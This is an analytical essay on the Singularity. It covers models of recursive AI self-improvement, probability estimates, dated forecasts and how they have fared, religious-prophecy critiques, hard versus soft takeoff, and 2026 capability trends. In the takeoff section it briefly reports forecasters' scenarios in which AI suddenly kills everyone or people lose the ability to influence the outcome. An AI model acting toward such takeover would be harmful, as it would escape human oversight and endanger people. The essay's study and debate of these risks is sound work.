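In a paper presented on GovAI's page, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others argue that automation could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Adding researchers answers More's objection better than faster thinking does, because he had assumed that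 a human community could keep up by sharing out the work. Hinton and his co-authors think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but don't claim that it will. They say that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

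Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the feedback is. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more human researchers or more computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

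a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when existing algorithms get 1% more efficient, b is the percentage rise in that rate when AI capability increases by 1%, and c is the percentage rise in capability when algorithms get 1% more efficient. If a + b × c is below 1, growth slows down. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising. In traditional industries, a is well below 1, which is Hanson's and Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find. AI research has the additional loop b × c, which may or may not be large enough to bring the total to 1 or more.

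Cunningham and colleagues then put in rough numbers, using an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 of a point. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, that rise would increase productivity by about 1%, enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency, and the process would sustain itself. They estimate that each point actually makes research about 9% more productive. At that rate, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and the effect fades.

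So the condition for the last step didn't seem to hold in September 2026, though the estimate is very rough and relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising and might cross the threshold soon. They also reject Good's "unquestionably", because a machine able to design better machines might still run into diminishing returns or a bottleneck. For instance, if AI speeds up only some of the algorithms a system needs, growth may spurt and then stop when the rest hold it back.

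They also discuss Chalmers's worry about unrelated abilities. AI might improve very quickly at the narrow skill of optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, and much more slowly at the broader skills that affect the economy. That could be an intelligence explosion of a sort, but it might not change civilisation much.

The speed of AI progress is also an unreliable guide to the strength of the feedback. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a system can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. When organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. A company that finds its own feedback too weak for an explosion therefore can't rule out that one is under way across the field.

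### Several routes, one success

Vinge was confident partly because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, of which AI was only one, and Clark told the Extropians that one working path was enough. Suppose that AI, uploading, computer networks and biological enhancement each have a 20% chance of producing a Singularity. If the four are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%.

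But this calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all four need the same thing, such as another century of well-funded research, and that the chance of getting it is 30%. Then the chance of a Singularity can't be more than 30%, however many routes there are. If each route still has a 20% chance overall, it must have a two-in-three chance when the research is funded. At least one route would then almost certainly succeed with that funding, so the total chance would be just under 30%, about half the earlier figure.

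Vinge's routes share some conditions. AI, uploading and networks all require people to manage extremely complex software, and he thought failure to do so was the most likely reason a Singularity would not happen. Biological enhancement depends less on such software, so it might still work if the other routes fail. But Chalmers expects a biological brain to limit how far enhancement can go, and he thinks emulation would need to be combined with another method to exceed the human level.

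The value of having several routes therefore depends on what someone means by a Singularity. If any greater-than-human intelligence that transforms civilisation counts, each route adds a partly separate chance of one. If a Singularity requires superintelligence, every route has to overcome diminishing returns. If Thorstad is right that good ideas run out for any researcher, an uploaded or genetically enhanced scientist would face the same problem as an AI.

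### Multiplying the steps

Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 exchange, later approached the probability from the other direction. Instead of adding routes, Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took the AI route and multiplied the chances of its steps. Step A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Step B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. Step C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of a Singularity is:

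p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

For each step, Nielsen asked what the lowest value a reasonable sceptic could give was, and the highest a reasonable enthusiast could give, instead of arguing for a single value.

| Step | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human-level AI | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A: rapid self-improvement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
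| C, given B: a transformed world | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Singularity | 0.2% | 73% | about 1% to 50% |

Nielsen ruled out more extreme values because people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nobody understood the brain or intelligence very well, so he thought anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% or a 99% chance was claiming to know too much.

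Nielsen's method makes it hard either to dismiss the Singularity or to treat it as settled. Even the sceptic gives it one chance in 500, and an enthusiast who gives every step 90% still has more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Nielsen's figures leave out routes other than AI, which would raise the total somewhat. They also depend on his limits for each step. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, so he would presumably put B below 0.1 and say he had given the careful argument Nielsen asks for.

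The 2026 evidence affects some of these steps more than others. If the sceptic now gives human-level AI a 90% chance and keeps the other numbers the same, the probability of a Singularity rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, which is still small. For it to rise much further, the sceptic would have to change their mind about B, and the best reason to do so would be evidence that the 9% return estimated by Cunningham and colleagues had risen above 15%.

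## The dates given for the Singularity and how they have fared

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, so almost no one alive today could see his prediction proved wrong. Others named a year, and some of those years had passed by October 2026. They didn't all predict the same event, so the table lists what each predicted.

| Who and when | Event | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
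| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match the brain and a runaway follows | 2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | The Singularity, as a target | 2005 | Missed, but not a prediction |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
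| Kurzweil | Machine intelligence far exceeds that of all humanity | 2045 | Open |

### Dates that have passed

Good's date is the easiest to score. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. His wording allowed for that outcome, since an event with a 60% chance, for example, should fail to happen four times in ten.

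Yudkowsky got 2021 from a calculation. In an essay that he first wrote in 1996 and kept revising, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what would happen to the growth of computing speed once AIs were doing the research. He supposed that speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. When AIs as capable as people take over, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

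2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, computing speed becomes infinite after four years unless physical limits prevent it. He calculated the date from the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and wrote that the numbers matched in 2021. Even if he meant that computers would match the brain in that year, the runaway growth should have finished by 2025, so the prediction has failed on either reading.

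Its weak point was assuming that a computer with the brain's raw power would soon think as well as a brain. Chislenko had warned in 1998 that if people could already model an insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would only let them model a lot of very fast insects. The hardware arrived more or less on time. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) wrote that it still seemed to be following the path forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but he was still waiting for machines that could think as well as people.

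Yudkowsky's other date appeared on his T-shirts, which read "Singularity 2005". He explained in 1998 that this was a target, which makes it part of a plan to hasten the Singularity. His actual guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030, although he said he wouldn't be surprised if it came the next day. He also said he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules. That is a very high estimate for a program of the early 1980s. At 5% each, twenty equally promising programs would be expected to produce about one Singularity.

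### Dates still open

Vinge gave his prediction in two forms. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. This version is hard to judge, because people might have had powerful enough hardware by then without knowing how to use it.

The main text is more precise. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid a prediction whose date keeps moving back, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit is four years away.

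He based this range largely on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, which would happen between 2002 and 2032. But some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought a single neuron might compute so much that the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in 2012 and the larger one in about 2058. So even if hardware improves steadily, the date is uncertain by nearly half a century.

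Vinge never changed the range. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he said the dates were still reasonable. These notes appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), the version that More and Vita-More reprinted. When friends asked in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, he said it was still the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe and gave the same years.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* lists 2045 next to Vinge's 2030, but the two dates refer to different events. According to the blog post *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics*, Kurzweil chose 2045 as the time when computer-based intelligence would greatly exceed all human brainpower combined. Vinge's Singularity requires only one superhuman intelligence, so both predictions would be right if the first one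 appeared in 2030 and machines overtook humanity as a whole in 2045.

Chislenko distrusted dates got by extending a curve. He thought people always fix on whatever quantity is about to peak, first population, then energy use, space travel and computing. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge agreed that people do this but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers plausibly have something to do with creating superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to watch computing power, but it doesn't establish how much is needed.

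### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that the experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

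Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

These groups disagree less than the dates suggest, because their definitions are so different. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Metaculus's weaker system has to pass a conversation test, do well on the maths section of a US college entrance exam and master an old Atari game, among other things. The stronger one has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and be able to assemble a model car. A machine could pass all these tests and still not meet the institute's definition, for example because it was a poor lawyer.

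The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, closely tracks how quickly the longest task that AI can handle is growing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, systems that can do a two-day job would manage a two-month job about a year and a half later. Using this rate to date automated AI research also requires deciding how long a task the systems must handle, and forecasters who agree on the rate can give dates years apart because they choose different lengths.

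None of these events is a Singularity. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system that at least matches an average person and "AI+" for one that beats the best. The institute's AGI is above the first level but need not reach the second. Someone who expects diminishing returns on research, as Thorstad does, could accept 2032 for general AI and still expect no intelligence explosion. The forecasts do bear on Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, which falls between Metaculus's two medians and long before the institute's, so it is still plausible but far from certain.

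### The comparison with religious prophecy

A group sounds a lot like a religious sect when it expects a transforming event, names the year and then has to explain why nothing happened. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer begins by saying he is amazed that smart people believe preposterous things. His examples are Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

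People on the forums had noticed the resemblance to religious prophecy. In the 1998 exchange, More described the Singularity as technological excitement combined with Christian hopes for the end of the world. Broderick thought it a pity that its expected date, somewhere between 2020 and 2050, was so close to the dates that superstitious people were proposing. Yudkowsky reinforced it by calling the event the "Techno-Rapture" and saying that his first allegiance was to the Singularity rather than to humanity.

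Brin put the idea in a long tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. His examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and the 1970s enthusiasm for space colonies. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society. He then said that he, too, thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, he argued, and humanity was doomed without a rapid increase in wisdom. This may be a good reason to want a singularity but is no reason to expect one, and it is the kind of thinking he had just described.

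Sandberg worried more about how the religious version affects discussion. Broderick quoted him as calling the Transcension, in which people become something unknowable, the most dangerous of his three versions of the idea. People say that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards and end the discussion there, much as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God. Sandberg also thought its overtones of eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, led people to see the Singularity as destiny and feel helpless.

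The most persistent critic was Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that transhumanists had given technical names to three attributes of God. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became superlongevity, and perfect goodness became superabundance. He called this way of talking "superlative". He thought each term gets its meaning from something ordinary, such as knowledge, healthcare or shared wealth, and its emotional force from religion. When a transhumanist replied that he openly held all three goals and asked how to achieve them, Carrico (2009) answered in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* that they weren't the sort of thing anyone achieves.

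Carrico's later criticism, in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), is more relevant to dates. He complained that the champions of AI had always been wrong about its imminent arrival but were undeterred, because they trusted Moore's law to deliver it. He thought faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses was. He also objected that talk of inevitable progress hides the people involved. New technology depends on funding, testing, regulation and political struggle, and any of these can turn out differently.

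Carrico is right that the Singularity is not inevitable. Transistor trends continue only while companies pay for them, and Vinge's belief that nobody could stop the Singularity depends on how governments and companies behave. But Carrico's point about abacuses holds up poorly now that AI companies report that their systems do research tasks that would take their staff days.

Some transhumanists accepted part of the critique. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that superlative thinking was nonsense and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it. An anonymous commenter on Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), whom others called Utilitarian, gave a better reply. Utilitarian granted that religious believers and Singularitarians share some motives, but pointed out that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want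 to get well. Only one of the two works, and finding out which requires looking at the evidence about the medicine.

This seems to refute the bare comparison with religion. Another commenter, jimf, objected that people inside the movement couldn't examine the evidence impartially, which is harder to answer. He recalled an SL4 member who blamed himself for nearly destroying the world one Christmas by trying to program an AI, and said nobody on the list had found this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the danger had been close to zero. But Utilitarian had also made their own estimates more cautious because of AI's history of failed predictions, so at least one person in these circles thought the failures mattered.

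Vinge came closest to accepting the charge against himself. He suspected he had taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any researcher who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. That is why he was wary of Yudkowsky's pairing of "good" with "inevitable", even though it moved him. His wariness was sensible, because a belief's appeal is a reason to check the argument for it more carefully, though it doesn't make the belief false.

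### What a missed date shows

How much a missed date should change someone's mind depends on how confident they were in it. Suppose two people each give an 80% chance that a Singularity will eventually happen. The first thinks that if it does, there is a 50% chance it will come by the end of 2030. The second puts that chance at 95%. If 2031 begins without a Singularity, the first person should lower their 80% estimate to 67%, and the second should lower theirs to 17%.

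Someone can avoid the fall by explaining away the missed date, as Worley expected most Singularitarians to do by blaming a disaster. Carrico's complaint applies here, because the missed date then doesn't count against the premise.

Vinge, by contrast, described in advance what the world would look like if he was wrong. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which software never catches up with hardware. Customers stop wanting faster chips, and manufacturers slow down, although faster chips are still physically possible. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly nerds in care homes are asking where the Singularity is.

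He half-seriously proposed a law for such a world, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which states that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of computing power would then improve software by the same amount, so a date predicted from hardware growth would be far too early.

Vinge's symptoms are more useful than his dates, because people can check them before 2030. In 1998 he said that if programmers kept using conventional engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He was roughly right about the methods. Engineers now train the strongest AI systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and the results are often as hard to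 predict as an animal. This is evidence against the failure he thought most likely, though it doesn't prove that a Singularity is coming.

Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have already failed, which counts against their sense of timing. Yudkowsky's failure also counts against treating raw computing power as a measure of intelligence. These failures do little damage to Good's feedback argument, which is about what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, not when someone will build one. For the same reason, a successful date would prove less than it seems to. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about when it would arrive, but it will still be unknown whether it can make itself much smarter.

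## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

A machine that can make itself much smarter might take a weekend or a century to do it. Forum members who argued about whether to expect a hard (sudden) or soft (gradual) takeoff often misunderstood one another, because "fast" can describe how quickly machines improve, how quickly the economy grows, or how little time people have to respond.

### Three kinds of speed

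AI capability and economic growth don't have to speed up together. A company's AI might go from mediocre to superhuman in a month while the world economy grows by its usual 3% a year, because hardly anyone outside the company has used it. The economy might also grow very fast with machines that barely improve, if companies keep making copies of them. Whether people have time to respond depends on what they need to do, since a month is long enough to switch off a server but too short to negotiate a treaty.

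Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But as the research group AI Impacts points out, people rarely specify what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, by which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

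A takeoff can pass this test and still be alarming. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human work and its output triples every year. Suppose AI starts out producing about 1% as much as people do. Four years later it produces as much as they do, so the economy has roughly doubled, or slightly more if human output has grown too. In the fifth year AI output triples again, which doubles the economy. If human output stays flat, annual growth over the five years is about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. A government that took the year of 20% growth as its first clear warning would have one year left before the economy started doubling annually.

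Economic growth may also be a poor measure of technical progress. Hal Finney suggested in one post that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people absorb change had long limited growth. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect output to lag behind invention, but it doesn't limit how capable the machines in the laboratories might become.

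The time people have to respond also depends on how fast they think. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds running on faster and faster computers. If everything in it speeds up equally, its members won't notice any change. People outside could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could no longer make sense of what they saw. Hutter calls this a speed explosion and treats whether anyone in it becomes more intelligent as a separate question.

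### What the growth equations allow

A common way to model an intelligence explosion is to assume that the rate of progress depends on how capable the machines already are:

dA/dt = cA^(1+k)

Here A is capability, t is time, and c sets the overall pace. The number k measures whether each increase in capability speeds up research more than proportionally. If k is negative, growth is slower than exponential, as it would be if diminishing returns were strong enough. If k is 0, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals for ever. If k is greater than 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a definite time:

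t* = 1/(c × k × A₀^k)

A₀ is the capability at the start. The table shows what happens if A₀ is 1 and c is 0.5 per year.

| k | First doubling | Later doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 months | All the same length | Never |
| 0.1 | 16.1 months | Each about 7% shorter than the last | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | Each half as long as the last | 2 years |

The processes in the first two rows start out almost the same. Someone who timed only the first doubling would have to measure it to within about two weeks to tell the one that never becomes infinite from the one that does so in twenty years.

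Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the Singularity, preferred this form and so didn't expect a mathematical singularity. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil reasoned that doubling the number of people on a network makes it only a little more valuable to each of them, so its total value grows like n log n. Kurzweil also thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

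Almost nobody expects capability to become infinite, but Ord notes that the equations can still describe part of the process well. By the date at which they reach infinity, something they leave out must have taken over. In Hanson's 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. The term subtracts an amount that is tiny at first but eventually cancels out the growth. Benford is probably right that real growth always meets resistance, but it could do so just above human intelligence or a million times beyond it.

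### How long each generation takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Somebody, or some machine, has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that capability can become infinite by a definite date only if two conditions hold:

- **The generation times add up to a finite total.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
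- **The gains add up to infinity.** Ord calls this the boundlessness condition. The gains may shrink from one generation to the next, provided they don't shrink too quickly.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit. Ten years would allow about 12,000 generations, but no finite period would allow infinitely many, so capability would always be finite, however much each generation added.

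Suppose instead that the times shrink slightly faster, so that generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years. Infinitely many generations then fit into about 101 years, and even if successive generations gained only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the total gain would be infinite by then. This process has a mathematical singularity, but people would have a century to prepare for it.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled a much faster case in 1985, the same runaway in computing speed on which Yudkowsky based his date of 2021. In his model, once AIs do the research, computing speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years and speed grows without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

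But designing and making a faster chip must take some minimum time. The next table shows how much difference this makes. It gives computing speed as a multiple of the speed when the AIs take over, counting only completed doublings.

| Minimum time per doubling | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Infinite | – |
| One month | 4 | 64 | 262,144 |
| One year | 4 | 8 | 16 |

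If each doubling must take at least a month, the first five take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks. The sixth would take three weeks without the minimum, but it takes a month, as does every later one. Growth is then exponential and there is no singularity, though growth of 4,096-fold a year would still be overwhelming. If each doubling must take at least a year, speed doubles every year from the second doubling on, which is fast but somewhat like the past growth of computing.

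Solomonoff's full model also includes money. In Sandberg's summary, the community of computer scientists grows as people buy AI labour, and computing power per dollar rises faster as this community grows:

dC/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = aC

C is the size of the community, counting both people and AIs, R is spending on AI, x is computing power per dollar, and a is a constant. Suppose the original human community would double x every four years. If spending at first buys enough AI labour each year to match that community, the model reaches infinity in roughly four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth just over 21. Spending a hundred times less therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because most of the acceleration comes from feedback, in which more computing power per dollar buys more AI labour, which then improves computing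 faster. However, the model has no minimum generation time, so the table's objection applies to it too.

Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some of the loops by which AI could improve AI are short. Rewriting the software that runs around a model, for example, may take seconds, but the improvements soon run out if nobody changes the model itself. Better methods for a model's initial training take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

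He describes a plausible course in which progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. Engineers could find the middle of this process frighteningly sudden even though capability never approaches infinity.

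### Arguments for a hard takeoff

Vinge based his forecast of a very hard takeoff on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which must test each change on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that simulate those results much faster than brains should therefore bring a similar jump in speed.

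Hanson doubted that thinking speed and progress were so directly connected. He pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although brains had run at the same speed throughout. Finney answered that many things affect progress, and that computers might begin to matter only once they were powerful enough. This is possible, but it makes Vinge's claim hard to test beforehand, because anyone who believed in such a threshold would expect slow progress before it was reached.

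Vinge expected some routes to the Singularity to be more sudden than others. He thought AI had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff. Technology that boosts human intelligence might develop slowly and then explode, and it might emerge unnoticed from research that had seemed irrelevant. If society as a whole gradually became a kind of superhuman organism, the takeoff would probably be very gentle. Vinge recalled a conference attendee in 1982 who thought this had happened centuries earlier. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be far safer, but he expected a hard one.

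A takeoff can also be sudden because AI software lags behind hardware, a possibility Sandberg considered in 2010. If computers are already very powerful when someone writes the first program that thinks as well as a person, its owners can run it very fast or make many copies at once. If hardware is the limit instead, the first such program may need the largest computer in the world, and people will have more time to get used to it.

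Even Sandberg's linear takeover, in which machines improve at a steady rate, could look sudden. Yudkowsky suggested that people barely notice the difference between one subhuman machine and another, so AI seems to make no progress until it passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability. Vinge suggested that computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly."

### Arguments for a gradual change

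More argued that the world would slow a superintelligence down even if one appeared overnight. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than people were used to but far from instantaneous.

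Vinge expected less delay because he thought new technology would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. More's examples suggest that this is too optimistic for anything involving factories or large organisations. But More's argument is about how quickly machines change the world, and it applies less well to how quickly they improve one another. A company that already owns data centres can use its AI for AI research without first persuading anyone else to reorganise.

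More also said that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences were at work, since one or a few would not speed up the whole economy much. His argument doesn't account for the fact that people can copy software, so a few superintelligences could become many. Sandberg's survey of growth models found that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once copying can increase the supply of skilled minds.

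Chislenko denied that everything would change at a single point. He argued that extra computing power affects problems differently. Some need a certain amount and are then solved for good. Others benefit more from each addition than from the last, and a few, such as weather forecasting, had already stopped improving much. Even automatic design could be slow where testing takes a long time or mistakes are dangerous, as with software for spacecraft or nuclear power stations. He expected periods of faster and faster growth in many areas, which unenhanced people would find increasingly hard to follow.

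Christiano (2018) expects AI to transform the economy before anyone builds the most powerful systems. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone should build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would already be useful enough to change the world. By the time AGI arrived, the world would already be strange and probably everyone would be alarmed. In the fast takeoff he rejects, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

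Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, so there would be no year of 3,000% growth either. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project, argued that people could lose the chance to influence the outcome well before growth sped up. In one online discussion, Christiano put the chance of a soft takeoff at 70% and Kokotajlo put it at 30%.

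Their criticism weakens Christiano's test, though it doesn't refute his argument that weaker systems come first. A weaker AI might be good enough to speed up AI research and still have little effect on measured output, because firms need time to adopt it. The test could then miss a transition that was gradual inside AI companies and sudden for everyone else.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have estimated how much an explosion in software alone could achieve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that AI has taken over AI research completely. The result depends on how much this would speed up software progress at first, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of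 AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. On these rough guesses, the most likely result falls between Vinge's days or weeks and the decades that Chalmers allowed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already started. He expected people to find it manageable, because exponential growth looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. Every exponential curve looks this way from every point, however fast it grows, so the comparison can't show that the change will be slow enough to manage. Altman also recognised that the rate of progress would be very different if AI could do ten years of research in a year, or in a month.

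### What the trends of 2026 can show

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has since been fairly steady. A later Epoch estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. Three years of progress at the recent rate is about 45 points, so in Davidson and Houlden's 60% scenario, the best score would rise in less than a year by slightly more than it did from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

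A straight line on this index can represent exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency. If Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.065 of a point for each 1% gain in efficiency held throughout, every 15-point rise would mean that algorithms had become about ten times more efficient. Ord gives a similar example from chess, where ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's complaint that more computing power has brought only linear gains at chess, because whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them.

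The same conversion shows roughly how much acceleration the index can rule out. Suppose efficiency follows the growth equation and initially grows tenfold a year. If k were 0.1, the index would speed up from 15 to about 28 points a year within two years, which hasn't happened. If k were 0.01, it would speed up only to 15.7, too small a change for Epoch's estimates to detect, yet efficiency would still become infinite after about 43 years. The index therefore gives some evidence against strong acceleration since 2024, but it can't distinguish weak acceleration from none.

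METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, again measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later lowered its results for recent models by up to 20% to correct an error, and other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

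The doubling time has shortened once, which could equally mean that growth is faster than exponential or that a faster exponential trend replaced a slower one. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend is therefore least certain for the strongest models, which are the most likely to show whether it is still speeding up.

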